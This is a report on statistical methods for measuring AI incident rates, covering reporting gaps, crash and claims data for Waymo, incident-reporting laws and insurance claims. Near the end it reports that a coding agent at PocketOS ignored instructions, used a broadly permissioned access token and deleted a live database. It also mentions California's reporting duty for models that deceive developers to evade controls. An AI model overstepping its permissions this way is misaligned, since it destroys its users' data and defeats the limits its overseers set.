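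The most serious threat to the result is a fall in the share of incidents reported. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the last, while the share reported drops from 20% to 5%. The true number of incidents rises eightfold, from 500 to 4,000, although the recorded number only doubles. If use grew 19.26-fold over the same period, the recorded rate would fall by 90% and the true rate by 58%.

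If the true rate stayed the same, the share of incidents reported must have dropped by about 80%, for example from 20% to 4%. Such a drop in two years seems unlikely for deaths, but it is plausible for routine mistakes by agents, which stop being news once they are common. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AIID has grown.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm people in the United States had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. This much narrower question makes it easier to match harm to usage.

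| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose while the rate fell by almost half. Both results depend heavily on OpenAI's figures, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. They assumed that 0.15% of users have such a conversation in any week, so the estimated number of conversations is proportional to the number of users. They also assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that.

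OpenAI measured its responses on especially challenging conversations, so the shares of harmful responses are probably too high for ordinary ones. If they are too high by the same factor in both years, the estimated rate still falls. After allowing for errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while the rate fell at only 58.6%.

### Choosing a denominator

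*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats exposure as part of what an analyst sets out to measure, not as a correction to make afterwards. To see why, suppose the retailer's refund agent pays 40 wrong refunds in its first year and 80 in its second. Meanwhile, its conversations rise from 400,000 to 800,000, its refunds rise from 20,000 to 30,000, and a new model raises its token use from 400 million to 4 billion.

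| Wrong refunds per | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1,000 refunds | 2 | 2.7 | +33% |
| Billion tokens | 100 | 20 | −80% |

The rate per refund is the most useful here because only a refund can become a wrong refund, though other harms need other denominators. The agent got worse when measured per refund, even though its rate of wrong refunds per token fell sharply.

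| Denominator | Harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Claims per policy, or failures of a shared model | Counts a busy agent and an idle one equally |
| Tasks | Wrong answers and badly done work | Tasks differ in length and in what is at stake |
| Tool calls | Deletions, leaks and unauthorised changes | Most calls can't do such harm |
| Tokens | Harmful or copied text | Some models use far more tokens for the same work |
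| Spending | Rough trends across the whole market | Prices change, and companies' own models are missing |
| Money moved | Wrong payments and fraud | Leaves out harm that involves no payment |

Tokens and spending are popular denominators because providers and market researchers already count them. But Trout and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can use many times more tokens for a small gain in performance. Google's token count also includes the AI built into ordinary searches. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, spending grew 25-fold from 2023 to 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold from January 2024 to December 2025. The periods differ, but the choice of denominator can change a rate several times over.

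Tool calls are closer to what an agent does, but a rate based on all agents' calls would be a poor guide to the retailer's agent. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports that software engineering accounts for about half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, while customer service and finance account for only a few percent each.

An analyst could give more weight in the denominator to calls that are hard to undo. Xu and colleagues rate an email to an outsider at 0.80 for irreversibility and a database entry that the company can roll back at 0.20. But if the risk score already uses these ratings, weighting the denominator by them would divide the incident count by part of the score's prediction. An agent that sends many emails would get a higher score and also a lower incident rate, so an accurate score could look wrong.

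Counting each class of action separately is safer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes 12 classes, including moving funds, filing reports with regulators and changing who has access to a system. The analyst should count these actions for the whole system of agents, because several agents working together can complete an action that none could take alone.

For payments, dividing losses by the money moved allows fair comparisons between companies of very different sizes. If a shop's agent refunds $2 million in a year and $4,000 of that is wrong, the loss rate is 0.2%. A bank's agent that moves $2 billion and loses $400,000 has lost 100 times as much money, but its loss rate is 0.02%, a tenth of the shop's.

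Many insurers use none of these measures. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes policies for technology companies that add AI cover but base the premium on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. Those factors may not reflect a jump in AI use, which Trout and colleagues say is common when a company moves from a pilot to full operation. If their indices are roughly right, a simple charge per use would have outpaced recorded incidents, growing about five times as much from 2023 to 2025.

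### Estimating unrecorded incidents from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use it to count animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. For incident databases, the simplest version is:

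estimated total = records in A × records in B ÷ records in both

Suppose database A has 300 incidents, database B has 200, and 50 appear in both. B contains one sixth of A's incidents. If it also contains one sixth of all incidents, the total is 1,200. The two databases together list 450 different incidents, so 750 would be missing from both.

This works only if being in A doesn't make an incident more likely to be in B. Public AI databases probably violate this condition. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD, and notes that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. Suppose 6,000 incidents happened but only 1,200 reached the press. If A picks up a quarter of those 1,200 and B independently picks up a sixth, A will have 300 records, B will have 200, and 50 will be in both. The formula then gives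 1,200, the number of incidents that reached the press, instead of 6,000.

Missed matches between records have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 25 of the 50 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 2,400. The two errors could cancel out, and the analyst couldn't tell from the result.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded AI agent sessions on a test system that kept a complete count of actions, so the true total was known. During the experiment, Theodoro shut down the software that forwarded log entries. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no record. The estimate combined two activity logs with a record of the system's final state, such as which files had changed.

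With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, which lost entries in the same outages, it contained the true count in 10 of 277, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly delays. If all 23 count as failures, the three-record success rate falls to 90%.

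In earlier tests with simulated losses, when the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true count only 18.7% of the time. The intervals barely widened, so an analyst would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

Like the two logs, two news-based databases miss some of the same incidents, because neither includes those that no journalist covers. A company can get a more independent record of its own failures. The retailer might compare its agent's log with customer complaints, but customers who are refunded too much rarely complain. A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on complaints. If auditors check a random tenth of refunds and find 20 wrong ones, the total is probably around 200.

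An estimated count of missing incidents does not measure the losses they caused. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) extends capture–recapture to estimate both the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them. The same approach could in principle estimate the money lost in unrecorded AI incidents, but AI incident records rarely include an amount.

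### Bounds, hidden causes and late reports

An analyst who can't estimate the missing data can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds. Suppose an insurer asks 1,000 customers whether their AI agent had an incident, and 700 answer, 35 of them yes. If none of the other 300 had an incident, the rate is 3.5%. If all of them did, it is 33.5%. The only assumption is that the answers are correct, but the range is too wide to set a price.

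Assuming a minimum reporting rate narrows the range. Suppose 1,000 deployments with high risk scores report 60 incidents and 1,000 with low scores report 20. If each group reports at least half of its incidents, the high-scoring group has 60 to 120 incidents and the low-scoring group has 20 to 40. The high-scoring group therefore has 1.5 to 6 times as many, so the ranking holds. If either group might report as few as a quarter, the range is 0.75 to 12 times, and the ranking could be wrong.

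Srivastava and Sah recommend such bounds for incident databases, together with E-values. An E-value shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a difference in risk:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The risk ratio (RR) is one group's incident rate divided by the other's. For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is about 5.4, which means a hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 5.4 times as common in the riskier group and made incidents 5.4 times as likely. If either ratio is lower, the other has to be higher.

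This helps answer whether company size explains the Bitsight results. The worst-rated companies had 4.8 times the risk of the best-rated, which gives an E-value of 9.1. Judging by SecurityScorecard's figures, the largest companies have about six times the incident rate of the smallest. For size alone to explain the 4.8-fold difference, large companies would have to be at least 20 times as common in the worst band as in the best, so size probably explains only part of the difference.

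E-values offer much less protection against missing reports. If companies with high-scoring agents are three times as likely as others to report their incidents, a risk ratio of 3 will appear even if both groups have the same true rate. The E-value of 5.4 would then overstate how robust the result is, because a threefold difference in reporting was enough to produce the entire ratio.

Late reports are easier to correct for, because past delays show how many more to expect. Suppose an analyst has 190 reports of incidents from 2024 and 150 from 2025, a fall of 21%. If past delays suggest that 95% of the 2024 reports and 60% of the 2025 reports have arrived, the estimated final totals are 200 and 250, a rise of 25%.

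Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found a similar reversal in data breach notices to authorities in eight US states. Raw counts fell for breaches after 2020, but counts adjusted for reporting delays rose in every state. At least 80% of breaches were reported within a year, and 90% within a year and a half. Delays were also getting longer, so the researchers let them change over time in their model. A model with fixed delays would have predicted too few late reports.

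Avanzi and colleagues' method assumes that companies eventually report a constant share of breaches. To make this more plausible, they analysed each state separately and used only breaches from after notification became mandatory. A change in the law can obscure any real trend in breaches. In Australia, notices rose by 712% in the first year of mandatory reporting, but breaches themselves are very unlikely to have risen eightfold. AI incident databases that rely on the news have no mandatory reporting rule to keep the share constant, and adjusting for reporting delays can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports.

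### Which tests survive missing reports

Underreporting affects rankings the least, provided that every score band reports the same share of its incidents. The analyst doesn't need to know that share, although fewer recorded incidents make the comparison less precise.

Missing reports also lower the measured AUC, because deployments with unreported incidents count as safe. The effect is small when incidents are rare. If 5% of deployments have an incident and three quarters of these go unreported, a true AUC of 0.70 will be measured as 0.69. If half of deployments have an incident and half of these go unreported, it will be measured as 0.63.

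The difficult part is finding a group of companies that report incidents in the same way. Indiana requires companies to report every data breach that affects its residents, while Washington requires them to report only breaches that affect more than 500. Avanzi and colleagues found that 7% of the breaches Indiana published affected more than 500 residents, compared with 90% in Washington. A ranking of companies across both states would partly reflect this difference in rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, so they are a poor basis for ranking AI companies. An insurer could make a fairer comparison among its retail customers that have the same deductible and duty to report.

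A trend in recorded incident rates reflects a real trend only if reporting changed by less than the recorded rate did. Recorded counts mostly can't show whether a score is calibrated, because an analyst who doesn't know what share of incidents was reported can't tell whether 30 recorded incidents mean 30 actual incidents or 300. But they can show that a prediction is too low. If a score predicts 10 incidents among a group of deployments and investigators confirm 30 separate ones, any unreported incidents would make the error larger. If investigators confirm five, the prediction might be too high, too low or correct.

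Uneven reporting distorts predictions of cost the most, because large losses are more likely to become public. Suppose there are 1,000 losses of $1,000 and 10 losses of $1 million, and a database records 1% of the small ones and half of the large ones. The average recorded loss is $334,000, about 31 times the true average of $10,900, but the recorded total is less than half of the true total.

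## Mandatory reports on cars, medical devices and AI models

An analyst can avoid much of this guesswork when the law makes companies report incidents and someone also measures how much the product is used. Driverless cars in the United States come closest to meeting both conditions, because crash reports are compulsory and one operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Researchers have used both sources to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. These comparisons provide the kind of outcome data needed to test a risk score, though they don't test one themselves.

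### What companies must report about a crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts the number of companies at 106 and sets out the current rules, which for self-driving vehicles are as follows.

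| Deadline | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving vehicle did the hitting |

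The rules used to be stricter. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that the deadline for reporting a fatal crash was one day until June 2025. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies no longer have to report a crash in which another driver hits a self-driving car and does less than $1,000 of damage. An operator's reported crash count can therefore fall without any change in its driving. Companies also no longer file a report for months without a crash, so an outsider can't tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them.

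NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, with some details removed, and checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints. It has declined to collect mileage because it uses the reports to spot defects early, not to compare companies. Without mileage, an analyst can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. If intersection crashes make up 40% of human drivers' crashes but only 10% of an operator's, its cars are relatively good at intersections, though they could still crash more often than human drivers overall.

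Crash reports and mileage together can distinguish a safer operator from a riskier one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined crash reports with mileage that companies had filed in California. In San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, and Cruise crashed far more often. By then, Waymo had driven only about a million miles without a driver, and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Even so, an insurer would probably have been wrong to charge both companies the same price per mile.

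### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
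| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the table are based on the number of Waymo crashes, about 183, 80 and 3 respectively. They don't include uncertainty in the human rates, which is the largest source of doubt.

Human crash rates come from police records, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore counts every 68 reported injury crashes as 100, which raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main finding doesn't depend on it. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those probably go unreported too.

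Waymo's second adjustment is for location. It gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's own injury rates are similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but its reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95.

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. After 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. After 56.7 million miles, they could analyze 11 types of crash separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% interval 87% to 99%).

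Waymo has a stake in these results, and it supplies the mileage and chooses the benchmarks. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. A more serious limitation for testing a score is that the results combine many software versions. Waymo decides before each release whether that version is safe enough, and the combined rate can't show whether it judged any one version correctly.

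### A count by the insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, accounted for unreported human crashes by removing minor crashes from the self-driving total instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total. They read the description of each self-driving crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund.

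Removing duplicates and events that didn't qualify left 736 crashes across all companies. Only 22% of these were judged to be crashes that people would or might have reported. For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

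Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before this selection. Counting all of them would have given Waymo a rate of about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 1.8 times the human rate from police reports. The conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report, which they acknowledge is subjective. A partial check supports this judgement, since the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of those judged too minor.

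Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the underlying rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's figures are 0.67 and 3.77. The two studies cover different periods and areas, and they define a crash differently. Both support the same ranking, but an insurer would expect more than twice as many injury crashes using Waymo's rates as using those from Teoh and colleagues.

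Part of the benefit comes from having fewer people to injure, since the Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. This reduces an insurer's losses but doesn't show better driving.

### Claims against Waymo

Crash rates don't show whether anyone sought compensation, so the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which people outside the insured car seek payment for injuries or damage. Its first study, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. The human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims on private cars, adjusted for the postcodes where Waymo drove.

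Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers. It had no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, compared with a human rate of 1.11 per million miles. The rule of three puts the upper limit on Waymo's true injury claim rate at about 0.79 per million miles. The result was therefore good evidence that Waymo's rate was lower than that of human drivers, but not that it was zero.

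A second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's main results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims where they would have had about 26. If the human baseline is exact, the 95% intervals for the reductions are roughly 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for injury.

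The better safety equipment on Waymo's newer cars explains little of that difference. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with human drivers in recent models.

This is the closest research on any AI system has come to the comparison an insurer wants. However, both studies compare how often people made claims, and neither shows how much insurers paid. Waymo was also closely involved, and three of the first study's six authors wrote Waymo's own crash studies.

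### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate rate for them. In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the study covered. At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have about one fatal crash in that distance, and there would be a one-in-three chance that it had none.

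At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo counted about three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so Waymo's count is evidence of fewer deaths but doesn't establish it.

If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is half the human rate, researchers would need roughly 1.1 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 330 million miles if Waymo's rate is one-fifth of the human rate.

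Until then, Waymo relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted the company's software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The test included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so it couldn't reveal kinds of fatal mistake that only software would make.

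### What experts can read from incomplete records

Most AI systems have no mileage data or mandatory reports. Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to examine how much an informed reader could learn without either. Incident counts based on news stories had matched California's official collision counts poorly, so the researchers tried reading the stories as experts would. They excluded Teslas with a human driver in charge, considered only California, and looked for changes in who was operating there.

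The researchers identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. Software that searched the official counts for sudden changes found several. The one nearest Cruise's arrival was in December 2021, about six months earlier, and the one nearest its exit was in August 2023, about two months earlier.

This is encouraging but a weak test, because the researchers already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the number of miles driven. This assumption rules out the kind of change a risk score should detect, such as a software update that makes the cars more dangerous. The researchers accept that their reading found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

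California's mileage data made it possible to calculate incidents per mile, which can't be done from descriptions of incidents alone. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, although the fall could be due to chance.

### Medical devices without a count of uses

Reporting has been mandatory for medical devices for much longer. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they recurred, so the system captures some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. If they know who made the device, they need to report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

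The FDA puts the reports in a public database but warns against using them to calculate or compare rates. Nobody has to report how often a device was used, so the device with the most reports may simply be the most widely used.

Mandatory reporting also misses harm that nobody connects to the device. A self-driving car records its own collisions, but software that reads medical scans has no sensor that detects a wrong diagnosis. Most AI agents likewise have no built-in way to detect the harm they cause.

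### New duties for AI systems and models

By late 2026, the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws requiring reports of serious AI incidents.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main rules postponed |
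| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model providers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
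| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to a state office | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU law classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty to report incidents will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

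The reporting duty for general-purpose models covers only the most capable ones. A voluntary EU code of practice sets more specific deadlines for their providers, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights or property.

Outsiders will see much less about AI incidents than they do about car crashes. The EU law doesn't create a public register of incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. These summaries can't show which system failed, so an analyst couldn't match an incident to a score. The laws also don't require companies to report how many tasks their systems performed.

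### Would an ordinary agent loss qualify?

Few of the losses that insurers of AI agents expect to pay would have to be reported under these laws. For high-risk systems, the EU's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that handles refunds or writes code isn't normally a high-risk system, so neither a $9,000 refund nor a deleted customer database would usually count. If a hiring agent illegally rejected older applicants, that might count once the rules apply, even if nobody could put a price on the harm.

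California's thresholds are much higher. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Knight Capital's $440 million loss would have fallen below the damage threshold even if an AI agent had caused it. A costlier accident might not qualify either, because the law covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Those causes probably don't include a faulty update that crashes computers.

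California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such events are reportable even if no one loses money, so the state's records could include important near misses but omit almost every loss that an insurer pays.

Reporting rules in older laws may cover more of these losses. If the retailer's agent emailed customers' personal details to strangers, EU data protection law would generally require the retailer to notify the authorities within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put those customers at risk. But the retailer wouldn't have to say in the notice that an AI agent sent the emails, so an insurer looking for losses caused by agents would have to ask the retailer what caused the breach.

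## AI losses in insurance claims, lawsuits and company filings

An insurer that pays for a leak caused by an AI agent may not have recorded the cause. Insurance claims are valuable evidence because they show what the insurer paid, but by late 2026 few were labeled as involving AI. Lawsuits and company filings are easier to search, but they mostly concern other harms and rarely show what anyone paid.

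### Claims without an AI label

Most insurance policies specify the kind of harm they cover, not the technology that caused it. If the retailer's agent emails customers' details to strangers, the retailer will probably claim on its cyber policy. If the agent gives a business customer bad advice and the customer sues, the claim may fall under professional liability. If shareholders sue the retailer's directors for exaggerating what the agent can do, the claim goes to directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance.

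Insurers hesitate to say which policies AI losses fall under. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four scenarios, including a deepfake payment fraud and an outage at an AI provider. It says that each scenario involves different policies but doesn't name them.

Silent coverage is therefore a data problem as well as an unexpected cost, because an insurer can know what it paid for a mistake without knowing that an AI agent made it. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that AI claims have begun to appear in lawyers' professional liability insurance. If a law firm loses a case because a chatbot invented citations, the client can sue for ordinary negligence, and the insurer may record the claim in the same category as missed deadlines.

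Some claims involving AI are filed under labels that don't mention it. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes "digital wiretapping" lawsuits that rely on a 1969 Florida law and target everyday website tools such as chatbots and tracking pixels. A search for "AI" would miss a claim filed under wiretapping, and an analyst who found it would still have to check whether it involved an AI chatbot or a tracking pixel.

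Policy wording also affects what customers tell their insurers. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. Customers have a reason to leave AI out of a claim if their policy excludes it, and to mention it if their policy explicitly covers it. An insurer's recorded AI claims could therefore fall after it adds an exclusion, even if its customers' AI agents do as much damage as before.

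An insurer could estimate how many AI claims it has missed by rereading a random sample of its unlabelled files. If it has 10,000 unlabelled claims and finds that an AI agent was involved in 10 of the 500 it samples, it has probably missed about 200, with a 95% interval of about 100 to 365. This estimate would still leave out claims whose files contain no evidence of the agent.

### What Allianz found in its claims

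Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, published a report on AI losses on 19 November 2026. According to the announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), AI would not rank among commercial insurers' top 20 causes of loss based on current claims data. But AI came second in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks, up from tenth a year earlier.

Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. Its announcement says cases such as vehicle accidents and shareholder lawsuits could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives that figure for each case. Either way, the figure is an estimate of potential rather than actual payouts.

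Allianz calls the confirmed losses the "tip of the iceberg", and its *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Employees often use AI tools without approval or documentation, and Hinton reports that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims.

This is plausible, but insurers would also see few confirmed claims if AI rarely caused insured losses. The announcement gives neither the number of confirmed claims nor an estimate of the hidden ones, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. Allianz also has a financial incentive to emphasize the risk, because worried companies buy more insurance.

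The report is most useful for sorting AI losses into four types by cause. Only some of these types could be used to test a risk score for the retailer's refund agent.

| Type of loss | Example | Relevance to the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agent pays a wrong refund | This is what the score should predict |
| AI-related | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI | None, since the company may not even have an agent |
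| AI-accelerated | A criminal uses a deepfake to trick an employee | None, unless the criminal tricks the agent |
| AI-dependency | An outage costs more because staff rely on AI | Relevant only if the score covers backup plans |

Many of the best-known losses are AI-accelerated. Hinton cites an FBI figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025, and the £20 million that the engineering firm Arup lost after a deepfake video call. Even a perfect risk score for Arup's own AI agents wouldn't have predicted that fraud. The claims data in Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) have the advantage of coming from a known customer base of more than 110,000 policyholders, but that report also focuses on how AI changes cyber risk.

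Losses from dependence on AI are hard to measure. In one case Allianz handled, an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform, which ran AI tools for forecasting, stock and warehouse work. Staff switched to paper, picked the wrong products and caused delays. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, says dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Checking this would require estimating what the same outage would have cost a retailer with a working backup process.

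Claims on policies written specifically for AI should be clearly labelled as AI losses. S&P Global reports that Testudo, a specialist in this market, recently launched such a policy, and that its chief executive calls generative AI cover a "fairly unique niche". A small market takes longer to produce enough claims to backtest risk scores. Its claims may also be unrepresentative, because insurers choose which customers to accept and some policies, such as Armilla's, pay only when performance falls below an agreed level.

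### Proving that an agent caused a loss

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company has to prove to recover a loss caused by its own AI system. When that system is an agent, investigators need to reconstruct the event, as in an ordinary investigation, and also establish the system's state at the time, including its model, instructions, memory and access rights, because any of these may have changed since.

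For the retailer's $9,000 refund on a $90 order, the claims file would need evidence on three points.

| What the file must show | Evidence | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could and couldn't do | Refund limit, access rights and approval rules | Nobody can tell whether a safeguard failed or never existed |
| What the agent did | Model version, instructions, documents it read, payment request and any approval | The mistake might have been a clerk's |
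| Whether the policy covers the loss | Policy terms and proof of the $8,910 loss | The retailer may have to bear the loss |

Leung and colleagues score each of these from 0 to 3. They don't treat a written instruction as a real limit if the agent can still break it. The coding agent at PocketOS reportedly had instructions not to touch the live database, but it found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete the data. A score that gave PocketOS credit for the instruction would have understated the risk.

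A validator doesn't always need all three kinds of evidence. For example, a wrong refund still counts in a test of a score that predicts incidents, even if the policy excludes it. The model version may matter more to a validator than to a claims handler, because the validator needs it to match the loss to the right score.

Many losses also have more than one cause. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes over responsibility among model developers, data providers, system integrators and users. Leung and colleagues count a loss if the AI system was a substantial cause, even if not the only one. If a clerk approved the $9,000 refund on the agent's recommendation, one insurer might attribute the error to the agent and another to the clerk. A validator has to use a fixed rule to classify such cases before looking at the scores.

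Better logs can distort a comparison between customers, as better detection of cyber attacks can. If safer customers keep better logs, the insurer can attribute more of their claims to an AI agent, and a score that ranks customers correctly may appear to rank them backwards.

### Which harms reach court

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied 559 US federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026. They searched for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, removed those where it wasn't central, and used a language model to classify most of the rest. The topic shares cover the 469 opinions they counted as relevant.

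| Topic | Share of opinions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.8% |
| Use of AI in legal proceedings | 27.1% |
| Consumer protection | 18.3% |
| Data protection | 9.2% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 8.1% |
| Discrimination and bias | 4.7% |
| Unfair competition | 3.8% |

Intellectual property accounts for 0.20% of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap between this figure and intellectual property's share of federal court cases comes from definitions, since a single researcher matched the database's categories to the study's. Copyright owners also have an established legal right and often enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit, and a customer given a wrong answer by a chatbot may lack both. Yu and Hutson conclude that federal court outcomes depend more on which harms existing laws recognise than on where AI causes harm.

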